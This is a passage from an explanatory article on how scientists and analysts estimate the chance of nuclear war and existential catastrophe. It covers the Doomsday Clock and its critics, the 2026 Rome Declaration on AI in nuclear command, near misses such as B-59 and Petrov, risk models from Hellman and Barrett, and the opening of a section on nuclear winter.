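The Indian broadcaster NDTV went further, reporting that humanity could face an existential catastrophe within roughly 35 years. The *Nuclear weapons problem profile*, a guide for people choosing careers and causes, puts the chance of a nuclear war in the next 100 years at 20% to 50% but the existential risk from nuclear war at about 0.01%, which implies that only one nuclear war in several thousand would be an existential catastrophe. Those figures are judgements too, and the other estimates of existential risk that it cites range from 0.005% to 1%. Gross's estimate of 2% a year comes to 87% over a century, well above the profile's range for nuclear war.

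### Rees's even odds and Hawking's deadlines

The best-known estimate from a physicist covers all causes together. In *Our Final Century* (2003), the British astronomer Martin Rees wrote that the odds are "no better than fifty-fifty that our present civilisation on Earth will survive" to the end of the century. His estimate is for the survival of civilisation, and people could outlive its collapse. Fifty-fifty is also an upper limit, so his statement is consistent with much lower odds of survival, such as one in ten.

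Even odds of survival over the 97 years that remained equal an average risk of about 0.7% a year. Gross's estimate of 2% a year is nearly three times that, for nuclear war alone. Both can be right, because Rees set only an upper limit on the odds of survival. At 2% a year, the chance of no nuclear war in 97 years is about 14%, which fits Rees's "no better than fifty-fifty". The two estimates conflict only if the odds of survival are close to even and nearly every nuclear war would end civilisation.

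Anyone can check the estimate of cosmic-ray collisions that Rees had made with Piet Hut. His fifty-fifty estimate, however, came from weighing a long list of dangers, including engineered viruses, nuclear terrorism and environmental damage, and he offered no formula for combining them. His one forecast specific enough to score was a public bet that a biological attack or accident would cause a million casualties in a single event by the end of 2020. The psychologist Steven Pinker took the other side, but the bet proved hard to settle because the answer depends on where Covid-19 came from.

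Stephen Hawking told the BBC in 2014 that full artificial intelligence "could spell the end of the human race". In 2017 he said that creating AI might be the best or the worst event in the history of civilisation and that nobody knew which. He gave no probability in either statement, whereas Rees did put numbers on risk.

Hawking came closest to giving a probability in his 2016 BBC Reith Lectures, where he said that the chance of a disaster to the planet in any given year may be low but becomes a near certainty over the next 1,000 or 10,000 years. He was referring to nuclear war, global warming and engineered viruses. If "near certainty" means 99%, the risk per century is about 37% over 1,000 years or about 5% over 10,000. Late that year he told an audience in Oxford that humanity would not survive another 1,000 years without leaving the Earth, and by the following May publicity for a BBC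 documentary gave his deadline as 100 years. No discovery in those few months could have justified a tenfold change, so the deadlines are best read as arguments for settling space.

Some physicists thought such warnings were overblown. Freeman Dyson, who helped create the modern quantum theory of light and matter, wrote in 2007 that "all the fuss about global warming is grossly exaggerated". He argued that climate models represent the motion of air and water well but clouds, dust and living things badly, a claim climate researchers can test. Physicists also disagree about how much harm warming could do. Gross accepts that climate change is dangerous but told Scientific American that it "can't kill all of humanity" by itself, whereas Hawking thought warming might make the Earth like Venus.

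### Setting the Doomsday Clock

Hawking and Rees helped present the Doomsday Clock in January 2007, when the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* first counted climate change among the threats. The *Bulletin*, a magazine that veterans of the wartime atomic bomb project founded in 1945, has published the Clock since 1947. Midnight stands for global catastrophe. Martyl Langsdorf, the artist who designed the Clock, put the hands at seven minutes to midnight because that "looked good to my eye", according to Scientific American's 2016 article *It's Doomsday Clock Time Again*.

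The editor of the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists set the Doomsday Clock alone until 1973, according to Lifehacker's *How the Doomsday Clock Works* (2018). A Science and Security Board now sets it each year. Its members include physicists, climate scientists and security policy specialists, and they consult a Board of Sponsors that includes eight Nobel laureates. In January 2026 they moved the Clock from 89 to 85 seconds to midnight, the closest it has ever been. The Bulletin's *It is now 85 seconds to midnight* (2026) cited three regional conflicts involving nuclear powers, an arms race among the United States, Russia and China, and the coming expiry of New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic weapons. It also cited record carbon dioxide levels, the possible creation of "mirror" bacteria that could evade natural defences, the military use of AI, and the spread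 of autocracy.

The astrophysicist Daniel Holz, who chairs the board, described the method to Liron Shapira, host of the podcast Doom Debates. He said the members study developments in each field, ask whether the past year made the end of civilisation more or less likely, and talk until they reach a consensus, with "no math involved."

The Clock can't be a probability, because nobody has defined how much risk a second represents or what period the reading covers. In 1991, as the Cold War ended, the Clock stood at 17 minutes to midnight, twelve times the current 85 seconds. The board has never claimed that catastrophe is now twelve times as likely. A move towards midnight means the board thinks the world has become more dangerous, but it doesn't show whether the yearly risk went from 1% to 2% or from 10% to 11%.

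The Clock has no definition of "doom" or time span, so Holz had to supply both when Shapira pressed him for a probability. He took "doom" to mean the loss of civilisation as people know it, from any cause, within about a century. There would be no electricity or functioning governments, but perhaps some survivors. He said he would be shocked if the chance were below 20%, and his own distribution peaked at 30% or 40%, perhaps as high as 50%. His estimate is close to Rees's figure for nearly the same event.

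Holz is also trying to write down a "doomsday equation". So far he has found that each risk looks moderate alone, but that even mild links between risks radically change the total. Climate change might kill relatively few people directly in the coming decades and still drive countries into a nuclear war. An AI system in a chain of command might launch nuclear missiles by mistake, and Holz asked Shapira whether that would count as a nuclear catastrophe or an AI one. Listing it under both would count the same deaths twice, while listing it under only one would understate the risk from the other.

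### Criticism and the Bulletin's replies

The 2016 Scientific American piece argued that the Clock measures only how worried the board is. A nuclear war could happen within hours, while the Greenland ice sheet would take a century or more to melt, so a minute on the dial might stand for anything from a day to a hundred years. The article also asked whether the board would eventually have to move the hands by seconds, and by 2020 the board was doing so.

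The physicist Lawrence Krauss, who had served on the Board of Sponsors, raised the same objection. In 2017 he co-wrote a newspaper article explaining why the Clock's hands had moved. Drollette (2017), in *Thanks to Trump, the Doomsday Clock Advances Toward Midnight*, noted that this was the first move made largely because of one person's statements, those of the new American president. By 2020 Krauss had left the board and wanted to retire the Clock. In an article quoted by The Spectator, he wrote that nuclear weapons could end civilisation in a day but greenhouse gases could not.

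Other critics suspect the board of political bias. The Heritage Foundation's *Why the Doomsday Clock Is Wrong* (2020), from a conservative American research group, complained that the board reads events in an "overwhelmingly liberal" way and blames the United States while ignoring US efforts to restrain adversaries. The charge is hard to assess because the board publishes its reasons but no rule for converting them into seconds to midnight. The Breakthrough Institute, which favours technological answers to environmental problems, worries more about the effect on readers. It argues that people who treat every risk as infinite can't weigh one against another or accept a small risk to reduce a large one. One example is nuclear power, which carries some risk but replaces fossil fuels.

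The Bulletin concedes much of this. Its editor, John Mecklin, told Scientific American that no equation produces the reading and that he understood why people mistake it for a calculation, though he would not reveal exactly how the board decides. Rachel Bronson, then the Bulletin's president, called the Clock "a judgment among experts", as quoted in The Dispatch's *Threat Level Midnight Forever*. According to the Bulletin's *The Doomsday Clock Through Time*, the magazine told Americans as early as 1949, when the hands moved after the first Soviet atomic test, that it was not advising them "that doomsday is near".

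The Doomsday Clock's main defence is that it gets attention. Alexandra Bell, who now runs the organisation behind it, asked in 404 Media's *The Doomsday Clock Ticks Closer to Midnight. Does Anyone Care?* (2026) whether a plain statement by scientists would reach as many people, and said that traffic to the website was up. Joseph Cirincione, a veteran of nuclear policy in Washington, told the same outlet that no rival symbol had come close, but he feared that a reading so near midnight "loses its power". Web traffic is evidence that people notice the Clock, but not that it changes how governments behave or measures risk accurately.

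### The laureates' assembly in Rome

Gross told Scientific American that he wants to alert people and institutions around the world to the danger, especially young scientists. The Lindau Nobel Laureate Meetings' *Appeal Nuclear Disarmament* (2026) names him as a co-initiator of the Mainau Declaration, a 2024 statement on nuclear weapons. A Nobel Laureate Assembly (2025) in Chicago then brought together about 20 laureates and some 60 nuclear experts. In July 2026 a larger assembly met for two days at Castel Gandolfo, the papal estate outside Rome, and also discussed AI. Its organising partners included Pugwash, whose *Global Nobel Laureates Assembly on Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear War* (2026) describes the aim as addressing the existential risks that AI and nuclear weapons create together.

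More than 200 people took part, including AI specialists from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, according to Clarke (2026), in *Nobel Laureates Call for Slowing AI, Nuclear Arms Races*. On 16 July they presented the Rome Declaration at the city hall. Over a dozen laureates signed it, as Diaz-Maurin (2026), in *AI for peace*, reported. The text, the Global Nobel Laureates Assembly's *Humanity at the Threshold* (2026), asks for the following on AI and nuclear weapons:

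- No automated system should ever make the final decision to launch.
- A treaty should prohibit the "reckless integration" of AI into nuclear command, control and launch systems.
- Nuclear states should review their forces for ways in which AI could help someone seize or manipulate them, and should refrain from cyber operations against one another's nuclear command systems.
- They should lower alert levels, lengthen the time leaders have to decide, and move away from launching on warning of an attack.
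- Nobody should start fully automated self-improvement of AI without the means to monitor it and stop it.

The declaration also supports a coordinated, verified slowdown of the most advanced AI development and calls for negotiations to eliminate nuclear weapons within an agreed time. Gross had not gone that far on nuclear weapons in April, when he told Ghose that his group wasn't recommending abolition, which he called idealistic.

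The rule about the final decision is clear, but it may be the easiest to satisfy only formally. Gross described to Ghose a president with 20 minutes to decide whether to send hundreds of missiles, and armed forces tempted to let a faster machine choose. Under that pressure, a human could formally make the final decision but do little more than approve the machine's recommendation. Longer decision times would address this more directly than a ban on automated launch. The treaty proposal does not define "reckless" integration, and negotiators would have to define it before anyone could verify compliance. Clarke quotes Nikita Gryazin of the European Leadership Network, who called the declaration a useful starting point whose practical value depends on governments turning it into rules.

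The declaration gives no probability for either danger, and the case for its requests doesn't depend on one. Giving a leader more time to decide makes sense whether the annual risk of nuclear war is 0.1% or 2%, provided it doesn't weaken deterrence. Whether it would depends on how adversaries would react.

### What physics adds to a judgement about politics

Gross's views on missile defence fall only partly within a physicist's expertise. He told Scientific American that Golden Dome, the planned American shield, will never work, because one missile can carry ten half-megaton bombs to the New York area and an attacker has practically endless ways to fool a defence. Physicists are well placed to judge this. He also predicted that the attempt would set off another arms race. He may be right, but that depends on what Russian and Chinese leaders believe about the shield and how they respond.

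Carlo Rovelli, a theoretical physicist who published a book against European rearmament in 2026, went further into politics. In a Guardian interview reprinted in nuclear-news' *Edge of Armageddon* (2026), he called the idea of a Russian military threat to Europe "ridiculous". His work on gravity has no bearing on that claim, so readers have reason to judge it only on the evidence about Russian forces and intentions.

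The Dispatch objects on these grounds to scientists who prescribe policy, and would rather hear from generals about how to deal with the threats scientists identify. But generals and diplomats have never seen a nuclear war between nuclear powers either, so their forecasts of one have no track record. Some of them share the scientists' alarm. Cirincione, who spent nine years working on military reform as a congressional staffer before his career in arms control, considers the Clock's reading accurate. The board that sets the Clock also includes policy specialists, so the objection applies more strongly to Gross or Rovelli speaking alone.

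Agreement among the physicists is weaker evidence than it looks. Holz and Gross know the same people, cite the same expired treaties, and both spoke at the signing in Rome. Gross said there that the nuclear danger is far greater now than thirty years ago, according to *Béke az MI korában*, from the Hungarian Catholic news service Magyar Kurír. Scientists who think the risk is small also have less reason to give interviews, so the public hears mostly from the worried ones.

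Physicists know what nuclear weapons would do, and they are used to asking how a small yearly risk accumulates, which most people underestimate. Neither is enough to estimate the yearly risk. Gross based his 2% on a figure he had heard from others and on events that anyone could read about in a newspaper. His estimate would deserve more weight if he had derived it from the record of past crises.

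## Estimating the chance of nuclear war from history and models

No state has attacked another with a nuclear weapon since the United States bombed Nagasaki on 9 August 1945. That record reached 81 years in August 2026 and is the firmest evidence available about the yearly risk of nuclear war. Many people who estimate the risk make little use of it. Their assessments rest largely on intuition and range from zero to certainty, according to *Nuclear War as a Global Catastrophic Risk* (Scouras, 2019).

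### Three estimates from 81 quiet years

Dividing the number of nuclear attacks since Nagasaki by the number of years gives a risk of zero, which is too optimistic, because something that hasn't happened in 81 years could still happen in the next one. The French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace found a way round this. His rule of succession starts by treating every yearly probability between 0 and 1 as equally plausible, and then gives less weight to the ones that fit the record badly. After *n* years with *s* events, the average is

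(*s* + 1) / (*n* + 2)

For no events in 81 years, that comes to 1/83, or about 1.2% a year.

Laplace's starting point is strange for nuclear war, since it makes an attack in the first year as likely as not. The British statistician Harold Jeffreys preferred a starting point that gives more weight to probabilities near 0 and near 1. His version of the formula, (*s* + ½) / (*n* + 1), gives 0.5/82, or about 0.6% a year. Reasonable people can reach estimates that differ by a factor of two from the same 81 years because they started with different beliefs.

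A third calculation needs no starting belief. It asks how high the yearly risk could be before 81 quiet years became a real surprise, with less than a 5% chance of happening. The usual shortcut is to divide 3 by the number of years, which gives an upper limit of about 3.7%. (Solving (1 − *p*)⁸¹ = 0.05 exactly gives 3.6%.)

If the risk were fixed at 1.2% a year, the chance of at least one attack in a century would be 70%. Laplace's 1.2% is an average over many possible rates, which lowers the chance over the next 100 years to 55%. With Jeffreys's starting point, it is 33%.

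Some analysts estimate the yearly chance of nuclear war by counting the Second World War as one nuclear war and dividing by the number of years since. *A Model For The Probability Of Nuclear War* (Baum, de Neufville and Barrett, 2018) got 1 in 72 this way, and Rethink Priorities' *How likely is a nuclear exchange between the US and Russia?* (2019) got about 1.4%. Both warn against relying on the result. In 1945 only one country had the bomb, so it could attack without fear of nuclear retaliation, and no nuclear state has been in that position since 1949.

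### A safe world or a lucky one

Working backwards from a few possible rates shows how little the quiet years can settle.

| True yearly risk | Chance of 81 years without an attack |
|---|---|
| 0.01% | 99% |
| 0.1% | 92% |
| 1% | 44% |
| 2% (David Gross's estimate) | 19% |
| 5% | 2% |

The 81 years without nuclear war are strong evidence against an annual chance of 5%. They favour 0.1% over 1% by only about two to one, and they barely distinguish 0.1% from 0.01%. The record is therefore consistent both with the view that deterrence is nearly foolproof and with the view that the world had only about an even chance of getting through the Cold War without a nuclear war.

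Baum and colleagues point out that selection by survival, which also affects arguments from the Earth's long history, further weakens the evidence from the years without nuclear war. Suppose that a nuclear war at any time since 1945 would have halved the number of people alive today. If the true risk were 2% a year, only 19% of possible histories would contain no war, but 33% of the people looking back would be in one of those histories. The record would then favour an annual risk of 0.1% over one of 2% by about three to one instead of nearly five to one. Most nuclear wars would probably leave billions of survivors, so the years without one are still evidence of a low risk.

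### The submarine and the satellite

Near misses might add evidence, because they show how far events went before they stopped. But it is hard to say how close two of the best-known cases came to nuclear war.

On or around 27 October 1962, during the Cuban missile crisis, the US Navy dropped practice depth charges near Cuba to force the Soviet submarine B-59 to surface, not knowing that it carried a nuclear torpedo. The submarine had been unable to surface and contact Moscow for two days, and its officers couldn't tell whether a war had started. When the charges began to explode, the captain, Valentin Savitsky, ordered his crew to prepare the torpedo. He then consulted his political officer and Vasili Arkhipov, the flotilla's chief of staff, who was aboard by chance, and decided to surface.

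In the famous version of the story, the other two wanted to launch and Arkhipov refused. The submarine's communications officer later remembered it differently. According to Baum and colleagues, he agreed that Arkhipov had helped calm the captain and thought there had been a danger of an accident, but he said the crew never came close to firing on purpose. Sources also disagree about whether the crew could have fired without an order from Moscow.

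In *Probabilistic Risk Assessment* (2021), Martin Hellman, a Stanford engineer and co-inventor of public-key cryptography, suggests that if the reports are correct, a chance of around 25% that the torpedo would have been used is not unreasonable. His reason is that one of the two officers involved wanted to use it. The estimate is a judgement about one argument between two men, and it is far too high if the communications officer was right. It also covers only the use of a single torpedo, not the chance that a full nuclear war would have followed.

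The second case happened on 26 September 1983, less than four weeks after Soviet forces shot down a Korean airliner. A Soviet early-warning satellite signalled that missiles were on their way from the United States. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, suspected a false alarm and did not report an attack to his superiors. The satellite had in fact detected sunlight reflected off clouds at an unusual angle.

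Petrov stopped the alarm early, but several others would have had to make mistakes before it could lead to war. His superiors would have had to believe the warning, with no contrary evidence from other sensors, and the Soviet leadership would have had to order a launch within minutes. Nobody knows how likely each of those steps was, so the common claim that he saved the world is uncertain.

### What near misses prove

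Baum and colleagues compiled 60 incidents from 1945 to early 2018, including the Second World War. They fall into the following groups, based on how each could have led to war.

| Route to nuclear war | Incidents | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Deliberate escalation of a war or crisis | 29 | Berlin crisis, 1961 |
| Unintended escalation | 5 | B-59, 1962 |
| Stolen, unauthorised or terrorist weapon | 8 | Coup attempt in Moscow, 1991 |
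| Accidental explosion | 3 | Two bombs dropped on North Carolina, 1961 |
| False alarm | 15 | Petrov, 1983 |

These counts can't be treated as rates, because the list is incomplete, covers the United States better than more secretive countries, and includes incidents that vary widely in seriousness. One entry, for example, is the Islamic State's attempt to buy "red mercury", a fictitious nuclear material.

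Researchers also disagree about how close the serious cases came to nuclear war. *Too Close for Comfort*, a 2014 Chatham House report by Patricia Lewis and colleagues, argues that many came quite close. The French analyst Bruno Tertrais argued in 2017 that none since 1945 had. Rethink Priorities noticed that in many false alarms, one system reports an attack, the others detect nothing, and the officers conclude that it is a malfunction. In 1960 a new American radar detected the rising Moon and reported a Soviet missile attack with 99.9% certainty. No other evidence supported the report, and the Soviet leader was in New York at the time. In 1979 a technician loaded a training tape into a live computer, and the officers assessing the apparent attack ended their conference after six minutes because radars and satellites showed nothing. Rethink Priorities considers this pattern only very weak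 evidence that the safeguards work.

Some cases do not fit the reassuring pattern well. On 28 October 1962, radar operators in New Jersey reported that a missile was about to hit Florida. The radars that could have checked the report were not operating, and the operators realized their mistake only when nothing exploded. In the 1961 accident in North Carolina, five of the six safety devices on one of the bombs failed. The sixth worked, as a backup should, but a designer would not call the system safe after so many failures.

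Hellman compares each year to a coin toss in which heads means nuclear war. Every toss so far has come up tails, but in 1962 the coin teetered on its edge, and a coin that teeters is more likely to land on heads some day than one that drops flat. He argues that similar reasoning from near misses could have saved lives on the Concorde. No Concorde had crashed before July 2000, but its tyres had failed at least ten times as often as those of slower airliners, and more than one in ten of the Concorde's tyre failures had punctured a fuel tank. The fatal crash began with a burst tyre and a ruptured tank.

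A little algebra shows what near misses can and can't contribute. The yearly risk is the rate of near misses multiplied by the chance that one of them turns into a war. Finding another near miss in the archives raises the first number, but it also lowers the second, because it is another case that did not end in war. If Laplace's rule supplies the second number, the two effects almost cancel:

- 10 near misses in 81 years: 10/81 × 1/12 = 1.0% a year
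- 60 near misses: 60/81 × 1/62 = 1.2% a year
- 600 near misses: 600/81 × 1/602 = 1.2% a year

The number of incidents on the list therefore hardly affects the estimate. Evidence about how close each incident came to nuclear war could change it, but historians disagree about how close they came.

### Hellman's chain from crisis to war

Hellman's first model, from 2008, follows a single route to war, a repeat of the Cuban missile crisis. In a later lecture handout, *Nuclear Weapons, Risk and Hope* (2012), he lists its four steps: something happens that could start a major crisis over Cuba, it does start one, someone uses a nuclear weapon, and that use grows into a full-scale war. The yearly rate is the product

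rate of initiating events × P(crisis) × P(nuclear use) × P(full-scale war)

in which each probability assumes that the step before it has happened.

Hellman estimated the first two inputs from history. He counted three initiating events in 50 years, or 0.06 a year: the events that led to the Cuban Missile Crisis in 1962, President Reagan's threat of a new blockade of Cuba, and the American plan for missile defences in eastern Europe. Only the first became a crisis, so P(crisis) is about 0.33. The other two steps have never happened, and Hellman gave each a range of 0.1 to 0.5. He based the range for nuclear use on a study of the 1962 crisis and on its participants' later accounts. President Kennedy later put the odds of war at between one in three and even.

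The low estimate is 0.06 × 0.33 × 0.1 × 0.1, or about 0.02% a year, and the high estimate is 0.06 × 0.33 × 0.5 × 0.5, or about 0.5%. The 25-fold range comes entirely from the last two inputs, which are judgements. The first two are less certain than they look. Baum and colleagues object that three initiating events is a small sample, and that there could easily have been one or five. But multiplying the first two inputs always gives the number of crises per year, here one in 50 years, so the number of initiating events cancels out and the historical half of the model depends on a single crisis.

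Hellman calls the result a lower bound because it leaves out every other way a war could start. He compares it with the risk of living among 200 to 5,000 nuclear power plants, each with a 0.0001% chance of catastrophic failure per year.

Hellman's overall estimate, about 1% a year, comes from a rougher method meant only to find the right power of ten. He considers 10% a year almost surely too high, because at that rate the chance of avoiding nuclear war from 1955, when he dates the start of nuclear deterrence, to 2021 would have been about one in a thousand. The absence of nuclear war over those 66 years doesn't rule out 0.1% a year, so the argument against that figure depends on near misses, and readers who side with Tertrais have little reason to accept 1% over 0.1%. Hellman also uses "nuclear war" and "full-scale nuclear war" interchangeably, although he grants that a nuclear war could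 stay limited.

### A fault tree for war by mistake

*Analyzing and Reducing the Risks of Inadvertent Nuclear War* (Barrett, Baum and Hostetler, 2013) models the risk that Washington or Moscow mistakes a false alarm for an attack and launches its missiles in what it believes is retaliation. The model is a fault tree. Where any one of several events would be enough, it adds their rates. Where several things must all go wrong, it multiplies the rate of the first by the probabilities of the others.

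The branches follow the American warning procedure as it worked during the Cold War:

1. One sensor reports a possible launch, and officers hold a "missile display conference" to check it.
2. If a second type of sensor agrees, they hold a "threat assessment conference".
3. If they are highly confident, they call a "missile attack conference", and the president has to decide whether to launch before the incoming missiles land.

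Between 1977 and 1983, the first step happened 999 times, with yearly totals ranging from 43 to 255. The second happened six times. The third has never happened in the United States, as far as is publicly known. The closest Russian equivalent came in January 1995, when radar operators mistook a Norwegian research rocket for a submarine-launched missile. Nobody had told them about the flight, although Norway had announced it. President Yeltsin activated the case used to authorise a launch, but Russian satellites detected no further missiles.

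In a crisis the standard of evidence drops, and Barrett and colleagues assume that a warning from a single sensor could then reach the leader if nobody had explained it in time. The time available ranges from about half an hour for missiles fired from another continent to almost none for those from a nearby submarine. Barrett and colleagues put the yearly chance of a US–Russian crisis at 0 to 6%, most likely 2%, which they took from Hellman. They assume a crisis would last 13 to 30 days, as in the Cuban missile crisis of 1962. They also include nuclear terrorism that one side blames on the other.

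They had no launches from which to estimate the chance that a leader would launch, so they used the same starting assumption as Laplace. This assumption strongly affects the estimate because they knew of only one false alarm that had led a leader to consider an immediate nuclear response, the one caused by a rocket in 1995. One case without a launch gives an average launch probability of 1/3, while ten such cases would give 1/12.

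Barrett and colleagues then ran the model 10,000 times with inputs drawn from these ranges. When they allowed for a launch even during calm relations, the median yearly risk of inadvertent war was 0.9% and the mean was 2%, with 90% of the results between 0.02% and 7%. If leaders would believe an alarm only during a crisis, the median falls to 0.3% and the mean to 1%, with a range of 0.001% to 5%. Terrorism made little difference to the results, which depended most on the time available to decide, the number of serious alarms per year, whether the apparent attack came from land or from a submarine, and the chance that a leader would launch.

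In the model, a crisis occurs in about 2.7% of years on average. If crises alone produce a 1% yearly risk, then roughly one crisis in three would end in an accidental nuclear war. Kennedy's estimate was about the same, although it covered war from any cause. One in three is higher than in Hellman's chain, where the last two steps multiply to at most one in four for deliberate and accidental escalation together. If only one crisis in thirty would end in accidental nuclear war, the risk from crises is a tenth as large.

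Barrett and colleagues acknowledge weaknesses in their model. The alarm rates were already 30 years old in 2013, and the American command had stopped releasing them in the mid-1980s. The model also treats the Russian system as a copy of the American one. Barrett and colleagues check their model against the 37 years without an inadvertent war, which rule out a mean risk above about 8% a year, but nearly any plausible model would pass that test.

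### Fourteen routes to nuclear war

In 2018 Baum, de Neufville and Barrett extended the same approach to all nuclear states. Their model has two main branches, and the total rate is their sum:

rate of threats × P(deliberate first strike) + rate of false beliefs × P(mistaken retaliation)

In the first branch, a state knows it is not under nuclear attack and strikes first anyway. The trigger can be a direct conventional war, a proxy war or a crisis without fighting, and the escalation can be intended or unintended, which makes six scenarios. In the second branch, a state wrongly believes a nuclear attack has begun. Four of its eight scenarios begin with a real nuclear explosion that is not an act of war, such as an accident or a terrorist attack. The other four begin with a false alarm.

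Deterrence should work best against the three scenarios in which a state escalates on purpose. The other eleven all involve a mistake, so nuclear war could happen even if the leaders on each side were perfectly rational. Mistakes are not necessarily the larger danger, because just one of the fourteen scenarios could account for most of the risk.

Baum and colleagues decline to calculate a total probability. They would need to know how close each incident came to war, and they say that filling in the probabilities now would take considerable guesswork. Two of the fourteen scenarios have no known incidents.

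The estimates cover different events, which is easy to miss when they appear side by side.

| Estimate | Event | Yearly risk | What drives it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laplace's rule | Nuclear attack by any state | 1.2% | Quiet years and the starting belief |
| Jeffreys's version | Nuclear attack by any state | 0.6% | Quiet years and the starting belief |
| Hellman, 2008 | Full-scale war after a Cuban-type crisis | 0.02–0.5% | Chance that a crisis turns nuclear and then grows |
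| Hellman, 2021 | Major nuclear war from any cause | About 1% | How close the near misses came |
| Barrett and colleagues | US–Russian war by mistake | 0.9% (0.02–7%) | Decision time, serious alarms, chance of launch |
| Barrett and colleagues, crises only | US–Russian war by mistake | 0.3% (0.001–5%) | The same, and how often crises occur |
| Rethink Priorities | Nuclear war between any states | 1.1% | Average of history, surveys and forecasts |

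Most of the central figures lie near 1%, but they aren't independent. Barrett and colleagues took their crisis rate from Hellman and their launch probability from a rule like Laplace's, and Rethink Priorities included Barrett's median in its average. The mean of Barrett's main results for war by mistake between two countries, 2%, is also higher than the 1.2% that Laplace's rule gives for a nuclear attack of any kind by any state. Both can't be right, because war by mistake is only one kind of nuclear attack. The error is probably in Barrett's launch probability, which is generous.

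### The National Academies on such numbers

Hellman had long called for a serious scientific body to study the problem, and Congress ordered such a study in the defence act for 2020. The result was the National Academies' *Risk Analysis Methods for Nuclear War and Nuclear Terrorism* (2023). The committee examined how others had tried to estimate the risk but made no estimate of its own. It concluded that there is little direct evidence from which to calculate a probability, that the many possible scenarios depend on one another, and that analysts often have only expert judgement to rely on. Given those uncertainties, it found the policy relevance of an overall risk figure "unclear".

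The committee was more positive about narrower questions, such as how reliable a stockpile is or which of two measures reduces a risk more. The National Academies concluded that relative risks may be more useful to a decision maker than absolute ones, and easier to explain. A second report, from 2024, still recommends chains of conditional probabilities when data are scarce, so the committee did not object to the method that Hellman and Barrett used.

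Barrett's model is an example of what the committee had in mind. If both countries kept their missile submarines far from each other's coasts, and each believed that the other had done so, leaders would have longer to check an alarm. In the model, this cuts the median risk from 0.9% to 0.3% a year. Keeping both countries' forces off alert half the time, at moments the other side can't detect, cuts it to 0.5%. Moving the submarines also reduces the risk more in the crisis-only version, so the ranking holds even if analysts disagree about the level of risk. The ranking would change if the submarine agreement made a surprise attack easier, a danger that Barrett and colleagues raise but do not model.

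A funder comparing nuclear war with other risks still needs an absolute estimate, and the committee's doubts are a reason to use a wide range, such as 0.1% to 3% a year, instead of a single number.

### Do the old rates still apply?

These estimates all assume the future will resemble the past, and most of that past was a contest between two superpowers. Nine states now have nuclear weapons: Russia, the United States, China, France, the United Kingdom, India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea. That makes 36 pairs of nuclear states that could go to war, instead of one. Most of those pairs, like Britain and France, have no quarrel, but India and Pakistan have fought each other since both acquired the bomb. Neither Hellman's chain nor Barrett's fault tree includes India and Pakistan. The Carnegie Endowment's *Forecasting Nuclear Escalation Risks* (2025) considers a major conventional war between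 the United States and China, Russia or North Korea a realistic possibility.

New START, which capped the United States and Russia at 1,550 deployed warheads each, expired on 5 February 2026 and could not be extended again. The treaty had already partly stopped working, because Russia suspended its participation in 2023. According to 80,000 Hours' *Nuclear weapons*, China had about 500 warheads in 2024, more than twice as many as in 2020, and American defence analysts thought it might pass 1,000 by 2030. The world total, about 12,000, is far below the 70,000 of 1986, but much of the continuing decline comes from dismantling old warheads, and the number in military use has been rising since about 2017.

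None of the models includes treaties or arsenal size as an input. More warheads would make a war worse, but not necessarily more likely. The end of New START could still raise the probability of war indirectly, if each side knows less about the other's forces and assumes the worst, or if an arms race makes crises more frequent. In Barrett's model, crises account for about half of the 2% mean, so doubling their frequency would raise the total to about 3%.

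The model provides no way to tell whether the war in Ukraine already counts as such a crisis. It implies a risk of very roughly 1% to 2% per day of crisis, and at that rate the world would have had little chance of avoiding nuclear war for even one full year. Either the war has been much less dangerous than October 1962, despite Russia's nuclear threats, or the model overstates the danger of a crisis.

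Other changes have mixed effects on the risk. Newer sensors are better at distinguishing a missile from the Moon, but Rethink Priorities notes that digital systems are easier to hack, and armed forces are starting to use AI in warning and command. The National Academies' committee could not tell whether the overall risk was rising or falling. It was confident only that new technologies and the shift from two main rivals to several had increased the uncertainty.

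The absence of a nuclear attack since Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine doesn't establish how high the risk is either. Even if the risk had jumped to 10% a year in February 2022, the chance of reaching December 2026 without a nuclear attack would have been about 60%.

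## What nuclear war would do to the climate and the food supply

In a nuclear war, hunger could kill far more people than the explosions. Some of the soot from burning cities might rise above the clouds, where rain cannot wash it out, and absorb sunlight for years. The ground below would become darker, colder and drier, and harvests would shrink even in countries that took no part in the war. Scientists call this *nuclear winter*.

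Every estimate of famine after a nuclear war follows the same chain of events. Weapons explode over cities and set an area on fire. Some of the fuel in that area burns, some of that becomes soot, and some of the soot reaches the stratosphere, the dry, stable layer above the weather. The soot cools the surface, crops fail, and people starve unless they get food from another source. Climate scientists largely agree about what a given amount of soot in the stratosphere would do, but they disagree widely about how much would get there.

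### From Sagan and Teller to the present dispute

In 1983 the atmospheric scientist Richard Turco, the astronomer Carl Sagan and three colleagues coined the term "nuclear winter". According to *How Would Nuclear War Affect Climate?* (Ross, 2025), models from those years predicted twilight at noon and freezing temperatures in summer after a war between the superpowers. Sagan concluded that even a first strike that met almost no retaliation could ruin the attacker, because smoke from the enemy's cities would darken the attacker's own fields.

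Sagan's main opponent was Edward Teller, the physicist who in 1942 had raised the possibility of igniting the atmosphere. Teller, then at the Lawrence Livermore weapons laboratory, called him a "propagandizer". He didn't deny that a war might cool the Earth, but argued that nobody knew enough to say how much. Larger studies later in the 1980s rejected the most extreme forecasts of cold but supported the general conclusion. Then the Cold War ended, and most researchers worked on other subjects for nearly two decades.

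In 2007, scientists at universities and civilian agencies, including some who had worked on the question in the 1980s, took it up again. They studied the effects of a much smaller war, usually between India and Pakistan. They also recalculated the effects of a war between the United States and Russia, whose arsenals had shrunk, and found that it could still cool the Earth as much as the last ice age did. Many of these researchers work at Rutgers University, the University of Colorado and the National Center for Atmospheric Research. In 2018, scientists at Los Alamos, which designs American nuclear weapons, published a very different result for a war between India and Pakistan.

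### The soot equation

The amount of soot that stays high in the atmosphere is a product of six numbers:

soot = *N* × *A* × *F* × *B* × *E* × *L*

*N* is the number of weapons, *A* the area each one sets on fire, *F* the mass of fuel per unit area, *B* the share of that fuel that burns, *E* the mass of soot per kilogram of fuel burned, and *L* the share of the soot that rises high enough to stay aloft. Researchers measure the result in teragrams (Tg), or millions of tonnes.

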